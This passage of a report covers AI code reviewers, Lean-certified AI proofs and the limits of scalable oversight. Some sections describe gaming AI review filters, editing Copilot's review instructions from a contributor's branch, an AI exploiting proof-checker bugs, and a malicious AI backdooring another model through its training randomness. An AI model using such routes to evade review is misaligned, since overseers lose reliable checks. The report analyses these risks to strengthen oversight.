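Suppose a private repair takes 30 days, and a fifth of the attackers who matter already know about the flaw. If the report is published, all of them will know, so publishing reduces total exposure only if the repair then reaches users in less than six days. The kernel's maintainers release fixes for public bugs immediately, which could be fast enough for users who update quickly. Most curl users get a fix with the next release whether or not the report is public, so early publicity mainly helps the curl team keep up and helps distributors who want to adopt fixes early.

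Fixing a flaw protects only the people who install the new version. Stenberg expects updates to take even longer to reach users than the fixes take to write, while attackers can use the same AI tools immediately. HackerOne says attackers first exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. A project that publishes 22 fixes in one day improves its software, but it also shows attackers 22 flaws in the version that users who haven't updated are still running.

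Even so, leaving the flaws alone would be worse, because the duplicate reports show how easily other people can find them. The case for fixing flaws quickly is strongest when they are serious, like the one Tong found. For the many bugs that no user has ever encountered, it may be more useful to decide quickly that they can wait than to fix them right away.

In a comment reproduced in LWN's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, Tarreau expects much better software in the end, after "a huge mess that might last for a few years". Stenberg has heard people suggest that discoveries will level off, as they did after automated testing with unexpected input became common, but he notes that the tools are still improving and that developers keep adding new flaws. If undiscovered bugs are running out, separate searches with the same tools should increasingly find the same ones.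 A rising duplicate rate would then be an encouraging sign, at least until a new model finds flaws that the older ones missed.

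## AI systems as first reviewers of code, 2025 to 2026

Each bug fix is another change that somebody has to review. Many projects now have an AI system read changes first. GitHub opened a public preview of its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, in February 2025. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that by March 2026 the tool accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site and over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request.

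### What an AI reviewer does with a pull request

When a contributor opens a pull request, automated tests and an AI reviewer can start before a maintainer looks at it. The tests run the code and check that it does what somebody specified in advance. The AI reviewer reads the change, the surrounding code, any linked issue and any instructions from the maintainers. GitHub Copilot usually finishes its review within 30 seconds, according to GitHub's documentation. It comments on particular lines and often suggests replacement code that the contributor can accept with a few clicks.

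In one of GitHub's examples, a program retried a request whenever the server rejected it because the program had sent too many. Copilot warned that the program might retry forever if the server's response didn't include a wait time, and suggested a limit. A test would catch this only if someone had thought of that case.

How much work an AI reviewer saves depends on what the project lets it do. If it only advises, a maintainer still reads every pull request, along with the AI's comments. If it filters pull requests, some never reach a maintainer. If it decides, its approval can be enough to merge code that no person has read.

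Copilot's code reviews were at first only advisory, and by default they still don't count as approvals. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators could let Copilot give approvals that count towards the number a project requires. Administrators can restrict these approvals to certain files, and an approval lapses if the contributor changes the code afterwards.

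### What happened after maintainers adopted Copilot

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, November 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether an AI adviser reduces maintainers' work. The study followed 2,591 maintainers of 3,937 repositories from March 2024 to February 2026. The repositories were written mainly in Python, had at least 100 stars and were still active at the end of the study. Copilot began reviewing pull requests handled by 689 of the maintainers during that period, and the other 1,902 never used it.

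The researchers compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose adopters go from 10 pull requests a month to 13, while other maintainers go from 10 to 12. The researchers would attribute one extra pull request to Copilot, assuming adopters would otherwise have gained two, as the other maintainers did. Because maintainers adopted Copilot in different months, they compared each month's adopters with maintainers who had not adopted it yet.

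| Per maintainer and month | Change after adopting Copilot |
|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed | +10% |
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Pull requests from human accounts | +8% |
| Pull requests from bot accounts | +5% |
| Lines added per human pull request | −14% |
| Files changed per human pull request | −34% |
| Lines added per bot pull request | +4% |

The increase in workload is modest. On the study's logarithmic scale, a typical maintainer reviewed one or two pull requests a month, and the effect amounts to about one more every four months. Busy maintainers would notice it more. Copilot may also have written some of the extra comments.

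Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month after adoption, soon fell back to their earlier level, and eventually dropped below those of the comparison group, a reversal that the averages don't show. Pull requests from bots kept rising.

Xu and colleagues also measured how quickly projects merged pull requests. At any given moment, human pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were about 4% more likely to be merged than pull requests it had not reviewed, while bot pull requests it had reviewed were 21.5% less likely. Copilot's advantage shrank by about 2% each time the number of added lines doubled.

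Xu and colleagues attribute these results to a change in how people contribute. Contributors welcome the fast feedback at first, then hand more of their work to automated accounts. Maintainers find it harder to judge what these contributions are worth, and more pull requests fail.

The study's own data fit this explanation poorly. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and these sent just 1.7% of all pull requests. Most of the others followed fixed rules, for example by proposing an update when a library has a new version. More of these routine updates would not mean that people had delegated their programming. The study would also miss much of the actual delegation, because it counts AI-written code as human when someone submits it from a personal account.

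The lower merge rate for bots may have simpler causes. The team compared bot pull requests that Copilot had reviewed with all the pull requests it had not reviewed, most of which came from people. Bots' pull requests may always have taken longer to merge, perhaps because maintainers leave a routine update waiting until a newer one replaces it. The comparison would then show a gap even if Copilot made no difference.

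People may also have asked Copilot to review the bots' riskier changes. Copilot could not automatically review bots' pull requests until August 2026 (GitHub, 2026), so during the study somebody probably had to request each review. The researchers' model also treats a pull request that a maintainer rejected the same as one still waiting, so a lower merge rate doesn't show that more pull requests failed.

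The first-month jump could partly come from how the study dates adoption. It counts a maintainer as an adopter once Copilot has reviewed a pull request they handle, which is more likely to happen in a busy month. Activity would then return to normal regardless of Copilot's effect. The study excludes each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request, but this only partly corrects the problem. The later fall below the comparison group is harder to explain this way. AI feedback may have discouraged some contributors, or projects may have adopted Copilot during a burst of development that later ended.

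Maintainers who got Copilot as an adviser did not have fewer pull requests to handle, which is the most important finding for review capacity. Because Copilot only advised them, it removed no pull requests from the queue. It may have shortened each review, but the study did not measure time spent.

### People reviewing code written by agents

AI reviewers arrived at the same time as AI agents that open pull requests themselves. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code, using data from 300 open source projects between 2022 and November 2025. The increase is small in absolute terms, from an average of 1.76 comments per conversation about a block of changed code to about two.

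The count includes the agent's replies, so not all of the increase is work for the reviewer, but some replies do create work. In one project, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, then said it could not create pull requests. The conversation ran to 16 turns, and the reviewer complained that the agent should have stated this limit before making the offer.

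Many pull requests from AI agents get no recorded review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them in repositories with at least 100 stars and found no review on 61%. AI systems were the only reviewers of most of the rest, and a person helped to review 16% of the total. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a review, so the share that nobody looked at is probably lower than 61%.

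In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, the gap in human review nearly disappears, with people taking part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a test, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. A project could therefore have many human comments on AI-written code even if no one had assessed the code.

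### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainer

Automated tests are the oldest form of first review, and a study by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows how much people still have to judge after the tests have run. METR had four active maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written patches for 95 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability. The benchmark counts an issue as solved if the patch passes the project's tests, and 265 of the 296 patches had passed.

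The maintainers would have merged between a third and a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each patch they reviewed, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divides the AI patches' acceptance rate by 68%, so if maintainers accept 34 of 100 AI patches, the adjusted rate is 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

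Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or passed the tests without fixing the original problem. Haider and Zimmermann, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found similar concerns in 19,450 review comments on agents' pull requests. Besides asking whether the code worked, reviewers often commented on its documentation, structure, style, tests and security.

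METR warns against reading its result as a limit on what AI can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. Only four maintainers took part, and they could not run the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. But the result shows why a project can't merge whatever passes its tests, and why an AI reviewer given the project's conventions might catch problems that the tests miss.

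### What a filter saves

An AI reviewer that filters pull requests can reduce the number that people read. Suppose a project receives 1,000 pull requests, of which 100 are good, and the filter passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Maintainers then read 90 good pull requests and 180 bad ones, or 270 instead of 1,000, and lose 10 good ones. They read three for each good one they find, instead of ten. If each review takes an hour, they save 730 hours, or 73 for each good pull request lost.

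This works only as long as senders don't adapt. Many AI reviewers are available to anyone, so a sender can run the same one privately, reword the submission until it passes, and send only that version. Suppose rewording doesn't change the quality, and each version independently has a 20% chance of passing if the submission is bad and a 90% chance if it is good. After k attempts, the chance that at least one version has passed is 1 − 0.8^k for a bad submission and 1 − 0.1^k for a good one.

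| Attempts per sender | Good submissions passed | Bad submissions passed | Total for people to read | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 90 | 180 | 270 | 33% |
| 2 | 99 | 324 | 423 | 23% |
| 5 | 100 | 605 | 705 | 14% |
| 10 | 100 | 803 | 903 | 11% |

With ten attempts each, which an agent can make in minutes, the filter rejects almost nothing. It therefore no longer loses any good submissions, but it saves maintainers less than a tenth of their reading.

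The outcome is much better if revising a submission really improves it. With five attempts, 425 bad submissions that would have failed the first time eventually pass. If their senders fixed half of them while revising, about 312 of the 705 submissions that people read are good, or 44%. Maintainers read more than the 270 submissions they would have if nobody had adapted, but they get over three times as many usable changes.

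A filter is therefore most reliable when the easiest way to pass it is to fix the fault. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code comes close to this. An AI's general opinion of a change is easier to influence. Baumann and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, showed that superficial rewriting by AI can manipulate the scores AI reviewers give research papers.

According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so that people can test new instructions before merging them. A contributor can therefore change the instructions Copilot follows when it reviews their pull request. An attentive maintainer would see the altered file, but if a project uses Copilot to decide which changes people read, a maintainer might not look at that pull request.

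### The Linux kernel's AI reviewer

Linux kernel developers have argued openly about whether an AI reviewer helps them. In March 2026, Gushchin's *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* announced an AI system that reviews every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list and to several other lists. Google pays for the computing. In Gushchin's test, Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that developers had since traced and fixed.

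All 1,000 bugs had already made it into the kernel, so human reviewers had missed every one. The best argument for using an AI reviewer alongside people is that it catches a good share of what they overlook. Stenberg (2026), in *A human in control*, reports the same from curl, where AI reviewers often find another issue or two in a complicated change after people can find no more. More often than not, these are worth fixing. He still considers human reviews much better overall, since people notice other things and keep a change on track.

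Gushchin's test measured how many faulty changes Sashiko catches, but not how often it raises false alarms about good ones. He wrote that false alarms were much harder to measure, and that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes raised too many minor points.

Other maintainers disagreed about how much that matters. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Exelbierd (2026) recounts that Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of reviewing changes to the kernel's memory management, pointing out that about 60% of its reviews identified real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment. If every review had five comments and each successful one contained a single real bug, only 12% of the comments would be right. Stoakes did not oppose the tool, and mentioned checking its website in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (Stoakes, 2026), but wanted fewer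 false alarms before it started emailing its reviews.

The developers of ext4, one of the kernel's file systems, first sent Sashiko's reviews only to the author of each patch and the maintainer, and adopted the system once they were satisfied that false alarms were rare enough, according to Ts'o (2026) in *Re: Stop false review statements*. Another kernel developer, pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, would leave maintainers out for now. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in a recent set of his patches, and he thought authors should deal with its comments before asking a maintainer to look. A false alarm then takes up the author's time instead of the maintainer's, and the maintainer receives a better patch.

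### Comments that need reviewing too

An AI reviewer's comments add to what people have to read. Copilot averages about 5.1 comments per review, according to GitHub, although it leaves no comments in 29% of reviews. It may also repeat a comment that someone has already resolved. At one minute per comment, 100 reviews would take people about eight and a half hours to check.

Zhong and colleagues measured how often contributors used the code that reviewers suggested. Projects adopted 56.5% of suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, compared with 25,673 from people, so projects adopted about 14,500 from each group. For each AI suggestion they adopted, projects had to deal with about five others, compared with fewer than one for human suggestions. The AI comments were also considerably harder to read, judging by the length of their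 words and sentences.

An AI suggestion can be useful even if the project doesn't adopt its code. The team looked at 383 such unadopted suggestions. The code was wrong in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%, but in 24% the contributor fixed the problem the AI had pointed out in a different way.

Projects adopted human reviewers' suggestions most often, about three quarters of the time, when the suggestions drew on knowledge of the project, such as a recent change of name or a local convention. AI reviewers made hardly any such suggestions, and over 95% of their comments concerned defects or possible improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked many more questions than AI reviewers did about why a contributor had made a change. An AI reviewer may therefore relieve maintainers of looking for errors, but they would still have to decide whether the change belongs in the project.

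### Shared blind spots and responsibility

A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a human reviewer misses 30% of faults and an AI reviewer misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 15% of faults get past both. If the AI misses every fault the human misses, 30% still get through, the same as without the AI. Sashiko's results suggest that people and AI systems miss rather different faults.

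The same can't be assumed when AI also writes the code. An agent that gets the problem wrong when writing a fix may make the same mistake when reviewing it. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code. They did not test which faults these reviews missed. Since August 2026, Copilot has been able to automatically review pull requests by GitHub's coding agent, which will make such reviews more common.

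An AI reviewer that approves a faulty change can't be held responsible for the damage or maintain the code afterwards. When someone asks Copilot to write a change, GitHub does not count that person's approval towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. This rule guards against people carelessly approving work they requested. It would offer much less protection if a project let Copilot give the other approval.

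Stenberg refuses to let AI decide what to merge into curl, where people approve every change. One practical reason is that reading changes keeps him familiar with how curl works, which he says helps him find bugs, help users and make better decisions about the code. A maintainer who lets an AI reviewer approve routine changes saves time now, but may know less about the program when something breaks.

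## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check, autumn 2026

Mathematicians can check work more reliably than a software project that merges code on an AI reviewer's opinion. If an author writes a proof in a language designed for the purpose, a program can check every step, and people can establish that the proof is correct without reading it. By autumn 2026, AI could write such proofs in days, so checking even a very long argument took people little time, but their other work on a new result became no quicker.

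### How Lean works

Lean is the most popular proof-checking system among mathematicians. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one that a computer has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. Someone states the theorem in Lean's exact language. This requires a definition of "even", for instance that a number is even if it equals 2 × k for some whole number k.
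2. A person or an AI supplies a proof. If the two numbers are 2 × m and 2 × n, their sum is 2 × (m + n), so m + n is the k that the definition asks for. It makes no difference how anyone found the proof, how long it is or how badly it reads.
3. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems by fixed rules, and a single bad step is enough for it to reject the proof.

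A software test would try a few pairs of even numbers, but this proof covers every pair. Rewording a submission until it passes can work against an AI reviewer, but a proof checker accepts only a valid proof.

Writing formal proofs used to be far too slow for everyday use. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years, according to Hales. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI had generated its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Authors can therefore do much of the checking before a referee sees the paper.

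### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If true, it would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and a collection of Lean code, with no conventional paper. The code ran to about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

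The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who develop and use Lean certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.) They followed four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Computers did most of the work, but people had to make sure of several things:

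- The formal statement had to say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal sixteen months earlier, so nobody could have adapted it to suit this proof.
- The definitions behind the statement had to be right, because with a faulty zeta function it would be a theorem about something else. Mathlib also contains proofs that its zeta function has the properties mathematicians expect, such as a value of −1/2 at zero.
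- The code had to prove that statement and not a different one under the same name. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
- The proof could not rest on extra axioms. A Lean author can add an assumption in one line, even one that amounts to the theorem itself. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports finding only Lean's three standard axioms.
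- The code had to compile without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The checking programs had to be trustworthy. Volunteers ran several, written by different people in different programming languages.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. An AI could in theory exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had never seen one try without being told to. Using several independent checkers helps because they are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, including Breitner's own, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that set theory is sound.

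On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Its theorem statements matched Alpöge's word for word, so nobody had to study them again. Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted it after a five-hour run.

Few results will get as much help with checking as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem was famous, its statement was already prepared, and volunteers with powerful computers hurried to check the proof. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at it, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before the author could comment on the proof.

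### What Lean leaves to people

Someone who reviews a mathematical result has four tasks, and Lean makes only one of them reliably cheap.

| Task | Does Lean make it cheap? | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Establish that the proof is correct | Yes, once the proof is in Lean | Took a day |
| Confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims | Only if it uses definitions people already trust | Experts had vetted the statement in advance |
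| Judge whether the result is new and worth attention | No | Obvious |
| Understand the proof | No | Still in progress |

Xena shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean for all natural numbers makes a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, even though it has no valid proof.

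That mistake would soon be noticed. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. If someone stating Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true because no such number exists. A very short proof would pass every check, and only a person who read the statement would notice that it wasn't Fermat's theorem.

Reading a theorem's statement can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions were right. This is reasonable up to a point, since many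 errors in the list of groups would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but a proof would not reveal an error that made the theorem easier.

Lean also doesn't assess whether a theorem is interesting. It accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It doesn't search the literature to check whether someone has already proved the theorem.

Even for the Riemann hypothesis, understanding the proof has taken longer than certifying it. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI tools. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day, but it reduces the theorem to thirteen assumptions and fully proves none of them. AI can evidently draft explanations quickly too, but a mathematician who wants to use the ideas on another problem still has to read and understand them.

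Similarly, a reproducer for a software bug proves that a fault occurs but not that it matters. Anthropic's scanner supplied the curl team with a reproducer for each bug, but the team still had to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Mathematicians can safely leave a correct theorem unread for years, but a maintainer who leaves a report of a serious flaw unread puts users at risk.

### 722 papers in one day

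On 21 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board, but they instead set up AGMAI, an independent, unpaid group whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. After receiving more than 600 replies from other mathematicians, the group published advice for all AI companies on 29 September.

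AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the long-standing norm that authors should understand a paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It concludes that a company that publishes proofs nobody understands should pay for the work of understanding them, but should not direct that work.

A week later, OpenAI released 722 papers. They form 372 groups and came from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) examined what OpenAI had actually supplied.

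| AGMAI's advice | The release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Write readable papers that credit earlier ideas | OpenAI promised to improve this in future releases |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | OpenAI did so for ten results |
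| Supply formal proofs as far as possible | 42% had complete Lean proofs |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | OpenAI gave the total number attempted |

AGMAI had also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI replied that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics, and that it was working towards releasing this model.

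By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. The three had a sign error and no Lean proof, according to Xena. Lean is good at catching this kind of mistake, although people had found this one within four days.

Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people had still not done the necessary tests for many papers, though its author had no reason to expect failures. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or roughly one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, so readers could not assume that a result with Lean code had been verified. One of these papers settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

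Choosing what to read was easier than it is for a journal editor, because the model had worked on problems that mathematicians had already posed. But a commentator whom theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon wrote that most of the papers were hard to read, "even by experts". A colleague asked Claude for a better version of one paper and got it, and the commentator wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. Doing so would have taken little effort and saved every later reader some time.

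### Refereeing and credit

AGMAI would send only some AI-generated papers to referees. A mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should post it as a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as with any other work. Papers that nobody understands should go in an independent archive with permanent identifiers, a record of changes and, ideally, space for comments. Under this rule, somebody has to understand a proof before a journal asks a referee to do so. The rule depends on authors being honest about what they understand, and the editors of TMLR found that some authors could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

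Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) came out of a meeting of 32 mathematicians on 22 and 23 October. It likewise holds authors responsible for every claim in a paper, even if the claim has been checked formally or by AI. The participants did not settle how journals should handle the new papers, and suggested publication as a topic for a future summit.

Mathematicians have long given most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. The summit's participants want to move away from this, especially where anyone could get the argument from an AI tool with little work. They would give more credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, posing good questions and maintaining shared libraries. They would also value a student's independent proof or partial progress even if an AI-generated paper overlaps with it.

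If universities follow this advice, people will have less reason to produce theorems in bulk and more reason to explain them. But hiring committees will have more work, because judging how well someone explains a subject takes longer than counting papers. The report concedes that many of the changes it proposes may temporarily add to faculty workloads.

Some mathematicians also worry about AI-generated Lean code itself. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but warns that a rushed one could do "lasting damage". The unchecked definitions behind Axiom's theorem show one way this could happen. If a library contains a wrong definition, Lean will still accept the theorems other people build on it, even though they will be wrong in the same way.

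### OpenAI's answer

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and a new way of releasing them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still have to turn into scientific understanding. The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to study each result, and followed their advice on publication.

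The shepherds recommended a different approach for each field, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), which relays interviews by The Verge. OpenAI published the mathematical result, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, and left researchers to organise their own study of it. It would set up an outside group for the computer science result, which disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held back the physics result until a team of experts had decided how to release it.

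"Raw data" fairly describes papers that nobody has yet understood, and calling them that concedes much of what AGMAI had argued. But many of the researchers interviewed were annoyed that OpenAI had chosen the experts, and wanted the whole field to be able to work on verification. AGMAI had asked for the community to lead this work and for existing non-profits to distribute the money.

On 15 October, the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a joint effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) puts the total at $15 million in funding and other resources.

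If the whole budget for human work went to the October release, it would come to about $40,000 for each of the 372 groups of papers. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts are included and cost as much as successful ones, the range rises to $1,100 to $11,000. The budget for human work would then be about 4 to 40 times the cost of production. That ratio doesn't measure how much human work is needed, and the budget also has to cover whatever AI systems prove next. In November, OpenAI offered 200,000 researchers free access to its leading models, according to OpenAI's *Science*. The researchers can use the models to check and explain the existing papers, or to write more.

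## What the record implies for overseeing AI output

Companies that develop AI also use it to write code, run experiments and suggest new research, and their employees must decide which results to rely on. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided. Researchers often have in mind future systems that surpass every human expert, but maintainers and journal editors have already faced part of the problem.

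Most of the proposed methods use AI to help with the judging. Jan Leike has worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he describes a premise these methods share, that judging an AI system's work should be easier than producing it.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

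Leike defended the premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), using examples from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and managers spend far less time assessing work than their employees spend doing it.

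Leike estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviews of three hours each. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions, which he considers very high given the difference in effort. The figure is less impressive when compared with chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because both overlooked the same fault.

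Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, went further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that verification in practical research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could check an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano cited experience and gave little further argument there.

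The AI researcher Jason Wei argues more narrowly in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that only some tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but testing it takes years. Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. Once someone has written an answer key or a good set of software tests, checking each new solution takes seconds. Maintainers who demand a reproducer are asking the sender to do this preparation.

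Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, AI will improve fastest at work that people can check easily, and the work that still needs a person's judgement will increasingly be work that is slow to judge.

John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, rejects the premise as a general rule. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if checking were easy, people could safely delegate almost anything, and he traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to this point. His counterexample is a computer program that must eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a word and ends will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can check, for every possible program, whether it stops.

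If little is lost by rejecting unclear work, a customer can send back any program that doesn't clearly stop. A company can tell its AI to try again, but curl's team can't safely discard an unclear vulnerability report, because the flaw may be real.

Leike accepts that checking gets harder still when someone wants to hide a fault. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether somebody forged it. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in that model's training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run before someone has reviewed it, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

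Honest work can mislead reviewers too. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error. In other cases the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. A customer who can't program can see that an application works, but may not think to ask whether anyone will be able to modify it later.

### What P and NP have to do with it

Leike also appeals to computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. For example, a completed grid proves that a large sudoku has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find.

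Even if they are right, this supports the premise less than it seems to:

- NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. It can't tell anyone how many of the problems people care about belong to it, which is Wentworth's main objection.
- A quick proof of yes doesn't guarantee a quick proof of no. One input that crashes a program proves that it has a flaw, but a proof that it has none must cover every input, which is why the invented HTTP/3 attack on curl took so long to disprove. An overseer usually wants to know that nothing is wrong.
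- "Quickly" refers to a computer's time. Computers checked the 17 million lines of the first Riemann proof within a day, but a person would need more than a year to read them.
- The theory requires an exact definition of a solution. Nobody has one for whether a change belongs in a project or a result deserves attention.

The conjecture that P ≠ NP also concerns the hardest cases of a problem as its inputs grow without limit. A proof either way would not show whether a 300-line change is easier to review than to write.

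### Too little skill or too little time

Oversight can fail because reviewers can't tell good work from bad or don't have time to check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) covers both problems with the term "oversight capacity", which includes the expertise to understand AI research and the labour and tools to control it. The paper adds that an organisation may have this capacity but not use it, for instance to save money.

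Leike's premise is that a person needs less effort to judge something than to make it. This helps reviewers who lack time only up to a point, because whether they keep up depends on how fast machines produce work compared with how fast people judge it.

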